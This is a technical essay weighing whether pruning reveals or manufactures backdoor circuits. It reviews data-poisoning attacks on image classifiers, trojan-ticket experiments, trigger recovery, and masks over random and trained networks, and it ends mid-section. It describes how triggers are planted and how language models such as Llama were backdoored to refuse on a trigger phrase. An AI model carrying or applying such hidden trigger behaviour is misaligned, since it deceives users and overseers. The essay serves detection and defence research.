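# Whether pruning finds backdoor circuits or manufactures them

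## What is being claimed when pruning isolates a backdoor?

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone deliberately planted in a neural network. The network works normally until its input contains a particular pattern, the trigger, and then it gives the output the attacker chose. Researchers have found that they can delete almost all of a backdoored network's weights and keep a tiny remainder that still responds to the trigger but can do little else. Some think this remainder is the part of the full network that computes the backdoor. Others reply that deleting weights can itself build functions, so the pruning may have created the remainder's response to the trigger rather than isolated a mechanism the full network was using.

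### How a backdoor gets into an image classifier

An image classifier is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in pixel values and returns a score for each class, and the class with the highest score is its answer. Training starts from random weights and gradually adjusts them by gradient descent until the classifier's answers on a set of labelled images mostly match the labels. The classifier can learn any regularity that predicts the labels, including one that an attacker added to the training data.

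*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a backdoor attack on users who pay someone else to train a network, or who download one. The user specifies the architecture and checks the returned network's accuracy on held-out images. An attacker could add a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the output, but the user would notice the changed architecture. The detector therefore has to fit into the weights of the architecture the user specified. The attacker puts it there by poisoning the training data, without choosing which weights will implement it. The dispute is about where in the network those weights are.

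*Quarantine* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives a typical case. It uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. The attacker pastes a patch of 5 by 5 pixels into the upper right corner of 1% of them (500 pictures) and relabels those pictures as one class, the target class. If the target class is "automobile", the training set now contains frogs and ships labelled "automobile", and the patch is the only thing they share. A network trained on this set in the ordinary way learns to associate the patch with "automobile".

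Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the network classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of test images carrying the trigger that it assigns to the target class. A good attack scores high on both. When Gu and colleagues backdoored a classifier of handwritten digits with a single bright pixel, the attack failed on at most 0.09% of triggered images. The network's error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, so it would have passed the user's accuracy check.

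A network can have a high attack success rate without reacting to the patch. One that classifies every image as "automobile" has an attack success rate of 100% and, on ten equally common classes, a clean accuracy of 10%. To distinguish it from a network that reacts to the patch, we need to know how often it assigns the target class to *clean* images. This hardly matters for the full backdoored network, whose high clean accuracy already rules out the trivial case, but it matters a lot for a heavily pruned network whose clean accuracy has fallen to chance.

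### Masks and subnetworks

The list $\theta$ contains all the weights in the full, or dense, network. A mask $m$ is a list of zeros and ones of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry gives the subnetwork $m \odot \theta$, which keeps the weights where the mask is one and deletes the rest.

Suppose a neuron has four weights, $\theta = (0.8, -0.2, 0.5, -0.9)$, and a larger output from it pushes the classifier towards the target class. On one image with the patch, its inputs are $(0.25, 2, 1, 0)$. Multiplying each weight by its input gives $0.2$, $-0.4$, $0.5$ and $0$, so the dense neuron outputs $0.3$. The mask $(1, 0, 0, 1)$ leaves the subnetwork $(0.8, 0, 0, -0.9)$, which outputs $0.2$. The surviving weights are unchanged, but the neuron computes something else because the mask removed two terms from the sum.

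Four weights allow 16 masks. A small network with 270,000 weights allows roughly $10^{81000}$, which is too many to try, so the result depends on how researchers choose a mask.

### Choosing the mask

The oldest approach, magnitude pruning, deletes the weights with the smallest absolute values. If it deletes half the weights in the toy neuron, it keeps $0.8$ and $-0.9$. Because it chooses weights without using any data, it keeps $-0.9$ even though that weight's input is zero on the image in question.

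Magnitude pruning usually involves retraining. *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023) distinguishes one-shot methods, which score the weights once and prune straight to the target size, from iterative methods, which repeat a cycle of scoring, pruning and updating. One-shot methods can still include retraining, and *One Shot vs. Iterative* (2025) describes one-shot pruning as a single cycle of pruning followed by retraining. The main procedure of Chen and colleagues is iterative. Each round deletes the smallest 20% of the surviving weights, rewinds the others to their values early in training (epoch 3), and trains again on the poisoned data. Ten rounds leave about 11% of the weights. The surviving weights therefore have values from the latest retraining, which may differ from their values in the dense network that the attacker delivered.

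A mask can also come from a score computed on data. Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, attach an imaginary switch $c_j$ to every weight and estimate how much the loss $L$ (the measure of error that training reduces) would change if the switch went off. Testing millions of switches one at a time would take far too long, so they use the derivative of the loss at the point where all the switches are on, which a single pass forwards and backwards through the network gives for every weight at once:

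$$s_j = \frac{|\partial L / \partial c_j|}{\sum_k |\partial L / \partial c_k|}$$

For the toy neuron, the derivative is each weight's contribution times a common factor, so the scores are about $0.18$, $0.36$, $0.45$ and $0$. Pruning keeps the second and third weights. Taking the absolute value removes the sign, so the second weight scores well for its large effect even though that effect works against the target class.

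Lee and colleagues compute the score from one small batch of images before any training, then train the sparse network normally. Such scores can also be applied to networks that are already trained. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) do this in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, and they allow no retraining, so every weight either keeps its value or becomes zero. They wanted subnetworks that were already present in the trained network, and they judged each one by whether it reproduced the activity of a chosen internal unit across 2,000 images. Choosing weights by scores computed from data worked better than choosing them by size. For one unit in the image classifier AlexNet, 13 of the 12,864 groups of weights feeding into it were enough to give activity closely correlated with the original.

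The last option is to train the mask. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues, 2019) gives every weight an adjustable score, runs the network with only the top-scoring weights in each layer, and uses gradient descent to change the scores while the weights stay fixed. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (Zhou, Lan and colleagues, 2019) does much the same with a probability of keeping each weight. If the goal is a high attack success rate, the toy neuron's scores move in proportion to the contributions $0.2$, $-0.4$, $0.5$ and $0$, this time with the signs left in, so the first and third weights score highest.

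| How the mask is chosen | Mask | Subnetwork | Output on the triggered image | Are the weights retrained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0.8, −0.2, 0.5, −0.9) | 0.3 | – |
| Weight size | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (0.8, 0, 0, −0.9) | 0.2 | Usually |
| Score from data | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, −0.2, 0.5, 0) | 0.1 | Depends on the study |
| Gradient descent on the mask | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.8, 0, 0.5, 0) | 0.7 | No |

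The learned mask makes the neuron respond to the trigger more than twice as strongly as it did in the dense network. It does this without changing the remaining weights, by deleting the weight that suppressed the response. So the fact that the weights were never retrained is less reassuring than it sounds, because the search still optimized the mask, which had one adjustable number for every weight it could delete.

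### What the lottery ticket hypothesis says

Chen and colleagues take their procedure and much of their vocabulary from Frankle and Carbin's *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018). The hypothesis is that a dense network with random starting weights $\theta_0$ contains a much smaller subnetwork $m \odot \theta_0$, selected by a mask $m$, which *when trained on its own* matches or exceeds the dense network's test accuracy in no more training steps. Such a subnetwork is called a "winning ticket". To find one, Frankle and Carbin trained a network, pruned its smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to their starting values and repeated the process. On small image tasks, this produced tickets 10–20% of the original size or smaller. Subnetworks with the same masks but new random starting weights did much worse.

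The lottery ticket hypothesis is a claim about which subnetworks can be trained. It does not imply that such a subnetwork does anything useful before training, or that the trained dense network relies on that subnetwork. Frankle and Carbin come closest to the second idea in a separate conjecture, which they label untested, that gradient descent finds and trains a well-initialized subset of the weights.

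Ramanujan and colleagues make the stronger claim that a large enough network with random weights contains a subnetwork that performs well without any weight training, given the right mask (a "supermask"). Chen and colleagues use "winning Trojan ticket" to mean a very sparse subnetwork with a high attack success rate and clean accuracy near chance. This is a different kind of subnetwork, because its weights have been trained on the poisoned data and it works without further training. Despite the shared name, evidence for the lottery ticket hypothesis gives at most indirect support for reading Trojan tickets as mechanisms.

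Finding a subnetwork by pruning doesn't show that it is the only one, so calling it *the* backdoor circuit also deserves some suspicion. Grosse and Backes (2020), in *How many winning tickets are there in one DNN?*, found a different winning ticket after each training run, even from the same starting weights, though these were ordinary tickets, not Trojan ones.

### The inference in dispute

In its plainest form the argument has one premise and one conclusion:

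- A sparse subnetwork $m \odot \theta$ shows the backdoor when everything else is gone.
- Therefore the dense network computes the backdoor in the weights that $m$ keeps.

Chen and colleagues draw this type of conclusion when they write that "the Trojan effect is mostly encoded by the sparse pattern" of the ticket. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) draw a similar one about a language model in *SafeSeek*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse any request that began with a nonsense phrase, then trained masks over its neurons. One subnetwork, with about 1.7% of the neurons, gave the planted refusal on 100% of triggered inputs and almost no clean ones, so it was not just giving the same answer to every input. They take this to confirm that the backdoor is "localized within a compact, specialized subgraph".

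The premise is about the pruned network, but the conclusion is about the dense network, where all the other weights are present and feed into the same sums. Getting from one to the other requires further assumptions, chiefly that the kept weights function the same way in the dense network as they do alone. People who accept the inference argue that an arbitrary handful of weights would be unlikely to respond so specifically to the trigger. People who reject it point to the number of available masks and to the fact that the search often targeted the triggered behaviour.

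Claims that a backdoor has a specific location predate the argument from pruning and don't have to rest on it. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in a traffic-sign network that were active only when the trigger was in the image. They then multiplied the weights feeding those neurons by 20. In a version of the network retrained on Swedish signs, accuracy on triggered images fell from 61.6% to 45.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 74.9% to 68.3%. This evidence came from observing and altering a network without removing any of its weights.

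Whether the inference holds matters most obviously for removing backdoors. If a backdoor occupies a few weights, a defender can cut them out and keep the rest. Yu and colleagues report that deleting 0.42% of the neurons lowered the attack success rate from 100% to zero on the kind of data used to plant the backdoor, and to 0.4% on other data, with little loss of general ability. But the deleted neurons and the 1.7% that work in isolation come from two different masks. The reported overlap between the isolated circuit and the cleaned network is about as large as the circuit itself. Taken at face value, this means the cleaned network still contains nearly every neuron in the "backdoor circuit".

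Other pruning results are less clear. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) pruned backdoored language models, hypothesizing that backdoors are more localized than general abilities. For backdoors that switch off refusals, removing half the attention heads cut attack success from about 21% to 10%, and removing half the feed-forward layers cut it to 7%. The models kept about three quarters of their score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. For backdoors that turn the model's tone negative, pruning at the same level cut success from 46% to about 26%, with a similar loss in MMLU score. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis holds for the first kind and fails for the second. The difference at that level looks modest, since the refusal backdoors kept a third to a half of their original success rate and the negative-tone backdoors kept a little over half. The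 90% pruning level gives better evidence for their conclusion. There the negative-tone backdoor succeeded 61–81% of the time, more often than before pruning, though the models were by then guessing on MMLU and another language model was judging the tone of their output.

Detection depends less on the inference. Chen and colleagues use the pruned network to reconstruct the trigger, so it only has to respond to the same patch as the dense network, regardless of which parts of the dense network compute that response. But if pruning can also produce trigger-sensitive subnetworks from networks that nobody attacked, it could cause false alarms.

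The surviving neurons explain the dense model only if the dense model uses the same mechanism. Otherwise, a researcher who diagrams them and says "this is how the model decides to refuse" is describing only the pruned model.

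## What did the trojan-ticket experiments show?

Chen and colleagues pruned a backdoored image classifier until about 0.05% of its weights remained. The pruned network assigned 94.49% of triggered test images to the attacker's class but classified only 11.38% of clean images correctly. This is the most striking result in favour of tiny backdoor circuits, but we need to know whether the surviving weights are the dense network's own, and whether the pruned network reacts to the patch at all, before using the result to support a claim about the dense network.

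### Getting down to 0.05%

Chen and colleagues wanted a way to detect backdoors when the defender has no clean training data. They began by observing that pruning destroys a network's ordinary abilities sooner than it destroys the backdoor. A defender could therefore prune until the ordinary abilities are gone, then search the remaining network for the trigger.

The main results come from a ResNet-20s, a small image classifier with about 270,000 weights, trained on the poisoned CIFAR-10 set described earlier. The network then went through repeated rounds of pruning the smallest 20% of the remaining weights, rewinding and retraining. After $n$ rounds, a fraction $0.8^n$ of the weights remains, so reaching 0.05% takes about 34 rounds and leaves roughly 135 weights, spread over some twenty layers.

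A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the attack success rate, and so can't tell which of the 34 rounds produced a winning Trojan ticket. Chen and colleagues choose the round with a "Trojan score". They take the subnetwork $m \odot \theta$ from a given round, where $\theta$ now stands for the weights at that round, and fine-tune a copy for ten steps on the poisoned data. The copy keeps the mask but has new weights $\theta^{(10)}$. They then move in a straight line from one set of weights to the other, measuring the training error $E$ along the way:

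$$S = \max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1} E\big(m \odot (\alpha\theta + (1-\alpha)\theta^{(10)})\big) - \frac{E(m \odot \theta) + E(m \odot \theta^{(10)})}{2}$$

The first term is the worst error anywhere on the line, and the second is the average error at its two ends. Suppose the error is 88% before fine-tuning, 70% after it, and 90% at the worst point in between. The score is $90 - 79 = 11$ points. Without the bump in the middle, the worst point would be the 88% end, and the score would still be 9 points. A subnetwork can therefore score well just because ten steps of training change its error a lot.

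The formula does not refer to a trigger. When it works as a detector, it relies on the empirical finding that winning Trojan tickets usually sit in sharp minima, where a small change to the weights raises the error steeply. The score therefore tends to peak there. Chen and colleagues repeated the search ten times for each of several fine-tuning lengths and found that seven or more steps were generally enough to locate the ticket.

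The score does not always locate the winning ticket. It failed in 3 of 10 runs with different random seeds when Chen and colleagues tested a clean-label attack, in which the attacker leaves every label correct. They slightly distorted all the training images of the target class and added the trigger to them. The distortion made the images' real content harder to learn from, so the network was more likely to rely on the trigger.

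### Whose weights does the ticket hold?

Each round of the procedure ends with retraining, so the ticket's weights no longer have the values they had in the dense network.

Chen and colleagues don't explicitly say that the ticket's weights are retrained. They describe the weights as "learned" from the poisoned data, which fits retraining, but they also describe the ticket as "built upon" the original model, which could suggest that it inherits the original's weights. According to the instructions for their released code, the pruning script takes the location of the training data but no model, while the scripts that compute the Trojan score and recover the trigger take both. So the pruning run apparently trains its own networks from scratch. The ticket almost certainly holds retrained weights, but this is an inference from the method and the code's interface.

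If the inference is right, the headline result shows that 135 weights can carry out the backdoor on their own after 34 rounds of further training on data that contains it, assuming they do respond to the trigger. It doesn't show that they could do so with the values they had in the dense network. Nobody seems to have published the more direct test, which would apply the final mask to the original dense network and measure its behavior without retraining.

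Chen and colleagues also found winning Trojan tickets when they chose the mask by one-shot magnitude pruning or by SNIP. They take this as a sign that their approach is robust to the pruning method, and it is. But the SNIP result also weakens the localization claim. SNIP normally scores the weights before any training. If Chen and colleagues used it that way, the mask came from a network that had no backdoor yet, so the ticket can't be a piece cut out of a trained backdoored network. If a procedure yields much the same kind of ticket with or without a backdoored dense network to prune, the ticket is weak evidence about what that dense network contains.

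### Is the effect in the sparse pattern?

Chen and colleagues say that the Trojan effect is mostly encoded in the "sparse pattern", meaning which weights survive pruning. Read strictly, this claim implies that the backdoor should persist when the surviving weights change their values, as long as the pattern stays the same.

The paper's own fine-tuning experiment tests the prediction. The fine-tuned copy has the same mask as the ticket and differs only in its weights, yet its attack success rate was lower. The fine-tuning lasted only ten steps and used data that still contained the patch with the attacker's label, so it wasn't designed to remove the backdoor. The sharp minima also suggest that the values of the weights matter, since small changes to them can do a lot of damage. Ordinary lottery tickets similarly depend on their starting weights.

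The remark could still hold in a weaker form: the values matter, but only certain patterns can support the backdoor at this size. The evidence is that random pruning produced no winning Trojan tickets. Chen and colleagues conclude that an appropriate sparse structure plays a significant role in capturing the Trojan information.

There is a duller explanation for why random pruning failed. The first layer of a standard ResNet-20 for small colour images has $3 \times 3 \times 3 \times 16 = 432$ weights, and everything the network knows about an image passes through them. If pruning removes weights at random across the whole network and keeps 0.05%, the chance that none of those 432 survives is

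$$(1 - 0.0005)^{432} \approx 0.81.$$

In four out of five randomly pruned networks, no first-layer weight survives, so the image can't affect the output. Even when one does survive, the signal still has to reach the output through a few scattered weights. Random pruning could therefore fail because it cuts the path from input to output, whether or not it removes anything specific to the backdoor. A fairer comparison would use random masks that keep as many weights in each layer as the ticket does and leave a connected path.

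Removing 10% or 20% of the remaining weights per round produced winning tickets, but removing 40% per round did not. Chen and colleagues suggest that 40% is too aggressive to preserve the Trojan information. Yet one-shot pruning, which does all its pruning in a single step, is even more aggressive and succeeded, so aggressiveness alone doesn't explain the failure at 40%. The results do suggest that the outcome depends on the sequence of pruning steps, which would be surprising if pruning merely uncovered a fixed circuit in the dense network.

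### A network that always gives the same answer

The ticket may be assigning nearly every image to the target class, rather than responding to the trigger as assumed so far. Its clean accuracy of 11.38% and attack success rate of 94.49% are close to the 10% and 100% that a classifier would get by always choosing the target class.

Heavy pruning could plausibly produce something like this. The last layer of such a classifier normally adds a fixed number, called a bias, to each class's score. If the surviving weights carry little information about the image, the network will nearly always predict the class with the largest bias. Retraining would raise or lower each bias according to how common that label is in the training set, and poisoning makes the target label slightly more common than the rest. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class. If the attacker draws the 500 poisoned images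 evenly from all ten classes, the target class ends up with 5,450 images and each of the others with 4,950, so a network that had to guess the same class for every image would do best by guessing the target class.

The ticket doesn't give quite every image the same label. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, 1,000 per class, so 11.38% accuracy means 1,138 correct answers. At most 1,000 of these can be images of the target class, so the ticket correctly labeled at least 138 images from other classes.

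However, an *almost* constant classifier fits both figures. Suppose the ticket sends 94.49% of images to the target class whether or not they carry the patch. It would get about 945 of the 1,000 target-class images right. It would assign about 496 of the other 9,000 images to some other class, and 193 of those answers, or 39%, would have to be right to reach the reported accuracy. A badly damaged network could manage that without reacting to the trigger if it usually defaulted to the target class and named another class only for easy images.

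A real trigger detector could produce nearly the same figures. A network that output "frog" for every clean image and "automobile" for every image with the patch would also have a clean accuracy of 10% and an attack success rate of 100%. Chen and colleagues don't report the share of *clean* images that the ticket assigns to the target class, which would distinguish the two cases. The two published figures are consistent with any share from 0 to 98.6%.

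Random pruning produced no winning Trojan tickets, even though a network that can't use the image should be the most likely to collapse to a constant answer. If that answer had been the target class, the network would have met the definition of a winning ticket. The experiments also produced subnetworks with both low clean accuracy and low attack success, so a network that has lost its ordinary abilities doesn't automatically default to the attacker's class. The surplus of 500 labels is small, and perhaps chance in the last training steps often tips the default to another class. The collapse explanation still has to account for why the default was the target class under the other pruning methods.

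Clean-label attacks are even harder to explain this way. The attacker changes no labels, so all ten classes keep 5,000 images and a network that is guessing gains nothing by favoring the target class. Chen and colleagues report that the pruning curves for this attack look much the same as before. But the patch now marks every training image of the target class, so a tiny network that learned only to spot the patch would get a tenth of the training set right. Retraining therefore strongly rewards building a patch detector out of whatever weights are left, and even a genuine response to the trigger wouldn't prove that the detector came from the dense network.

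### Recovering the trigger

The best evidence against collapse comes from the second half of the method, where Chen and colleagues reconstruct the trigger from the ticket. They use an existing technique called Neural Cleanse. For each class $t$, it looks for the smallest alteration that makes a network $f$ assign every image to that class. The alteration has two parts: a stencil $s$, with a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and a pattern $\Delta$ that replaces the image wherever the stencil is close to 1. Gradient descent adjusts both to minimize

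$$\sum_x L\big(f((1-s)\odot x + s \odot \Delta),\, t\big) + \lambda \lVert s \rVert_1 .$$

The first term measures how far the network is from answering $t$ on the altered images $x$. The second is the sum of the stencil's entries, weighted by $\lambda$. That sum, the norm, is a rough count of the altered pixels and would be 25 for the planted 5-by-5 patch. If one class needs a far smaller stencil than the others, the method flags it as a backdoor's target. Chen and colleagues then cut the stencil down to the true patch's size, stamp the result on test images and count how often it works.

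They ran this search on both the dense network and the ticket, by default using 100 images of random noise because their defender has no clean photographs. For the coloured patch in the upper right corner, both searches identified the correct target class. The dense network gave a norm of 78.7 and a trigger that worked 48.0% of the time, while the ticket gave a norm of 29.8 and a trigger that worked 99.6% of the time. The ticket's advantage held in other settings. In every row below, the search on the ticket identified the correct class, while the search on the dense network missed it in at least one.

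| Attack, network and data | Correct class from dense network? | Dense network: norm | Dense network: success | Ticket: norm | Ticket: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured patch, upper right (ResNet-20s, CIFAR-10) | Yes | 78.7 | 48.0% | 29.8 | 99.6% |
| Coloured patch, bottom left (same) | No | 121.9 | 10.5% | 79.3 | 86.7% |
| Grey patch (same) | Yes | 196.8 | 71.4% | 68.0 | 91.2% |
| Clean-label attack (same) | Yes | 48.6 | 9.6% | 14.0 | 99.8% |
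| Coloured patch (VGG-16, CIFAR-10) | Yes | 83.3 | 33.6% | 15.0 | 100.0% |
| Coloured patch (DenseNet-100, CIFAR-10) | Yes | 6.4 | 13.7% | 67.8 | 66.9% |
| Coloured patch (ResNet-20s, CIFAR-100) | Yes | 149.9 | 13.8% | 132.7 | 98.7% |
| Coloured patch (ResNet-18, a subset of ImageNet) | No | 13.9 | 9.8% | 193.1 | 98.7% |

If the ticket assigned every image to the target class, the search would need no alteration, and the norm for that class should shrink towards zero. The norm was 29.8 on noise images. A network might treat noise differently from photographs, but when Chen and colleagues repeated the search with real photographs, the norm was 28.3 with ten and 40.4 with a hundred. Apparently the ticket does not assign every ordinary photograph to the target class unless the photograph is altered.

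This also counts against the almost constant classifier, though less decisively. If 94.49% of clean images already went to the target class, ten randomly chosen photographs would all go there 57% of the time, and no stencil would be needed. A stencil of 28 pixels would therefore be surprising, but it could still occur. A single photograph that didn't go to the target class could make a patch necessary. Chen and colleagues also stop the search early to save time, which could leave an unnecessary stencil only partly shrunk.

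The fact that the norm of 29.8 isn't zero deserves more weight than its closeness to the true value of 25. The norm was 79.3 with the same patch in the bottom left corner, and it ranged from about 11 to 68 with other architectures. For the ImageNet subset, where the planted trigger covered 64 by 64 pixels, the ticket gave 193.1 against a true value of 4,096. The most telling case is WaNet, an attack that subtly distorts the whole image instead of adding a patch. The search on the ticket still gave a norm of 28.5, and the recovered trigger worked 96.71% of the time. The search had found an effective route to the target class that can't have been a copy of the attacker's trigger.

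### What did the recovered triggers work on?

The meaning of the 99.6% success rate depends on whether Chen and colleagues fed the stamped test images to the dense network or to the ticket. If they used the dense network, the trigger recovered from the ticket also works on the model the attacker built. That would be good evidence that both networks are sensitive to the patch, although it wouldn't show that they compute this sensitivity in the same weights. If they used the ticket, they tested the trigger on the same small network it was optimized against, and it is unclear whether that network was already too easy to push into the target class.

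They don't name the network. The code's script for recovering the trigger takes a single model file, which is weak evidence for the second reading. The recovered trigger scored 99.6%, higher than the 94.49% that the ticket scored with the planted trigger. That could happen on either network. A search can find a pattern that works better on the ticket than the planted trigger does, and a dense backdoored network normally responds to its trigger almost every time.

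On the ImageNet subset, one of the subnetworks with low clean accuracy and low attack success pointed to the *wrong* class, yet the trigger recovered for that class worked 99.6% of the time. When Chen and colleagues gave the search the correct class, the dense network did nearly as well as the ticket, with 97.7% against 98.7%, so the ticket's contribution there was identifying the class. A working trigger shows that some small pattern can steer the network's predictions, and heavily damaged networks may be easy to steer.

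### Networks trained on clean data

Chen and colleagues also ran the search on a network trained on unpoisoned CIFAR-10. The ticket's norms for the ten classes ranged from 240 to 476, meaning the search had to overwrite roughly a quarter to a half of the image's 1,024 pixels to force any class. No class stood out, so the detector did not flag the network. The smallest norm was eight times the 29.8 that the poisoned network's ticket gave for the target class.

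No answer from the pruned clean network had a conspicuously small norm, as one would have if pruning had made the network always give that answer. So combining the Trojan score with heavy pruning doesn't always collapse a network, and here it didn't cause a false alarm either. This is the strongest control in the study, and it makes a full collapse of the poisoned ticket look unlikely.

The ten norms, however, describe only whether *some* small pattern can steer the pruned network. They don't include its outputs for images carrying the patch that the attacker would have used. When Chen and colleagues repeated the clean-data experiment with ten seeds, they counted two failures, in which the Trojan score put the peak in attack success in the wrong place. It is odd that there was a peak at all, because a network trained on clean data was never trained on the patch paired with the attacker's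 label. "Attack success" here can only mean the share of patched images that happen to land in the designated class. Chen and colleagues report the number of failures but not the height of the peaks. A high peak would mean that pruning can make a clean network look like a Trojan ticket, and a low one would be good evidence that it can't.

The ticket probably reacts to the patch. The norms on real photographs, the clean-label results and the lack of collapse in the control all support this, and the case against it rests mainly on two ambiguous summary figures. Counting the ticket's answers on clean test images would settle the question. The released code includes a pretrained model for the coloured-patch ResNet-20, and if that file contains the ticket, the count would take a few minutes.

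### Later studies

No independent replication of the ResNet-20s result seems to have appeared by late 2026, and Chen and colleagues last updated their code in October 2022. Researchers studying sparse backdoor subnetworks have since moved to language models and different pruning methods, so their work can support the general idea but can't confirm the original numbers.

The closest successor, the study by Yu and colleagues, does report the missing rate, which was close to zero for the Llama circuit described earlier. The rate was also close to zero in a second model, Qwen3-8B, where the circuit was larger, at about 6.8% of the neurons.

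One part of the mask search's loss rewarded the planted refusal on triggered inputs, and another part pushed the circuit's output on clean inputs away from the full model's normal answer. Yu and colleagues describe the aim as making the circuit produce the target output *only* for triggered inputs, but a circuit that refused everything would also satisfy both parts, since a refusal differs from the normal answer on clean inputs. The search didn't settle on that solution, so the near-zero refusal rate on clean inputs is informative. It is better evidence of a trigger-specific subnetwork than anything in the original experiments. The masks were also applied to trained models without retraining, so the subnetwork's weights came from those models, but this doesn't show what the mask search itself contributed.

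Collapse can also make a model seem free of a backdoor, as Yu and colleagues found when they looked for masks that *remove* one. A simpler version of their training method reduced the attack success rate to zero, but the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, also fell from 72.5% to zero, and its MMLU score dropped to about what guessing gives. They attribute the low attack success to the model's collapse.

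Hughes and colleagues give an example of the second kind in Qwen3-4B, a language model they hadn't pruned. They had trained it to label harmful requests as safe whenever a trigger word was present, and they compared the trigger with about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary. The trigger ranked first, but 97% of the random tokens also flipped the label, so they call the trigger's first place "vacuous".

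Their pruning experiment needs the same kind of baseline. At 90% pruning, the negative-tone models resemble a Trojan ticket, since the trigger appears to work and nothing else does. Before pruning, the models with the strongest negative-tone backdoors wrote strongly negative answers to only 1–3% of prompts without the trigger. Hughes and colleagues don't report this rate for the pruned models, which may have sounded negative whatever the prompt.

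## Can a mask alone create a function the network never learned?

A mask alone can create a function the network never learned if gradient descent optimizes the mask. The clearest evidence comes from networks with random weights. These networks were never trained, so if a subnetwork performs a task, training can't have produced the mechanism. Researchers have used masks to make random networks recognize digits, classify photographs and predict text. They have also proved that a wide enough random network almost certainly contains a subnetwork that closely approximates any given smaller network.

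### Masks on untrained networks

Zhou and colleagues discovered supermasks while investigating why lottery tickets train so well. They trained a small classifier on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and made a mask that kept the weights with the largest values at the end of training. Then they applied this mask to the network as it was before training. Without a mask, the untrained network got about 10% of the test digits right, the same as guessing. With the mask it got nearly 40%, even though every weight was either zero or still at its random starting value.

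This mask came from a trained network, so it carried some information from the training run back to the untrained weights. A stricter rule, which also removed weights whose sign had changed during training, raised accuracy to about 80% on MNIST but only to 24% on CIFAR-10. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the surviving weights with constants of the same sign, accuracy rose to 86% and 41%. The masked networks evidently didn't depend on the exact sizes of their random weights.

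Zhou and colleagues explain these results by treating masking as a kind of training. Suppose training moves one weight from 0.3 to 0.02 and another from 0.3 to 0.9. Magnitude pruning sets the first weight to zero, close to its trained value. The second weight survives and is reset to 0.3. Compared with their initial values, the mask has moved the first weight in the same direction as training and left the second unchanged.

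To test the explanation, they changed how the lottery ticket procedure treated pruned weights. If deletion only helped by removing unimportant weights, freezing those weights at their starting values should have worked as well as setting them to zero, but it generally worked worse. They then zeroed only the pruned weights that had moved towards zero during training, and froze the others at their starting values. This matched the usual procedure at low levels of pruning and beat it at high levels. The reverse rule, zeroing the weights that had moved away from zero, did worse than zeroing the same number at random.

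Training the mask directly, while the weights stayed at their random values, gave the best results. Accuracy reached 95.3% on MNIST and 65.4% on CIFAR-10, compared with 97.7% and 75.4% for the same networks with trained weights. Scaling up the surviving weights to compensate for the missing ones raised MNIST accuracy to 97.8%, which closed the gap on that dataset.

### How edge-popup chooses a mask

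The method of Zhou and colleagues draws a new random subnetwork at every training step, using the current probability of keeping each weight. Ramanujan and colleagues suspected that this randomness limited its performance, since the method would almost never draw the same subnetwork twice from a large network. Their score-based algorithm, edge-popup, removes the randomness.

Let $w_{uv}$ be the weight on the connection from neuron $u$ to neuron $v$, and $s_{uv}$ its score. The algorithm keeps the top $k$% of scores in each layer, so the input to neuron $v$ is

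$$I_v = \sum_u w_{uv}\, Z_u\, h(s_{uv}),$$

where $Z_u$ is the output of neuron $u$, and $h$ is 1 for a score in the top $k$% and 0 for any other.

The difficulty is that $h$ jumps between 0 and 1. A small change in a score usually leaves the mask as it was, so the derivative is zero and gradient descent has nothing to follow. Ramanujan and colleagues get round this by pretending, when they calculate the gradient, that $h(s)$ is simply $s$. The gradient then passes straight through to the score, which is why this trick has the name "straight-through estimator". With a learning rate $\alpha$ and a loss $L$, the update is

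$$s_{uv} \leftarrow s_{uv} - \alpha\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial I_v}\, w_{uv}\, Z_u .$$

A weight's score goes up if the weight pushes neuron $v$ in the direction that lowers the loss. This also applies to weights outside the current subnetwork, so a weight that the mask has removed can come back.

The toy neuron from earlier has weights that contribute 0.2, −0.4, 0.5 and 0 on an image with the trigger. If $k$ is 50% and the scores are 0.30, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.35, the mask keeps the second and fourth weights, and the neuron outputs −0.4. If the loss falls by one unit for each unit that the output rises, and $\alpha$ is 0.5, every score changes by half its weight's contribution. The new scores are 0.40, 0.20, 0.45 and 0.35, so the mask keeps the first and third weights, and the output rises to 0.7. This single step makes the neuron support the target class instead of opposing it, without changing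 any weight.

Ramanujan and colleagues prove that such a swap lowers the loss on the current batch of images if the loss is smooth enough and the swap changes the neuron's input only slightly. Edge-popup is therefore an optimizer in much the same sense as ordinary training, though it has fewer options for each weight.

On CIFAR-10, the masked random networks did best when they kept between 30% and 70% of the weights. Ramanujan and colleagues attribute this to the number of possible subnetworks, which is largest when the mask keeps half the weights. Widening the network also helped. When a network with six convolutional layers was wide enough, a subnetwork with half of its random weights was as accurate as the whole network after ordinary training. Wider networks gave better subnetworks even when the mask kept the same number of weights, so having more weights to choose from helps by itself.

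ImageNet is a much harder test, with over a million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Ramanujan and colleagues kept 20.6 million of the 69 million weights in an untrained Wide ResNet-50, and the pruned network classified 73.3% of the validation images correctly. A trained ResNet-34, which has 21.8 million weights, is equally accurate, but training the full Wide ResNet-50 gives 78.1%. They got 73.3% by giving all the weights in a layer the same absolute value and a random sign. Drawing the weights from a normal distribution instead gave 68.0%.

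### Masks on trained networks

A backdoored network isn't random, so it matters whether masks can also make new functions out of trained weights. Mallya, Davis and Lazebnik (2018), in *Piggyback*, took classifiers trained on ImageNet, froze their weights and learned a separate mask for each of several new tasks. These included identifying the artist of a painting and naming the object in a hand-drawn sketch.

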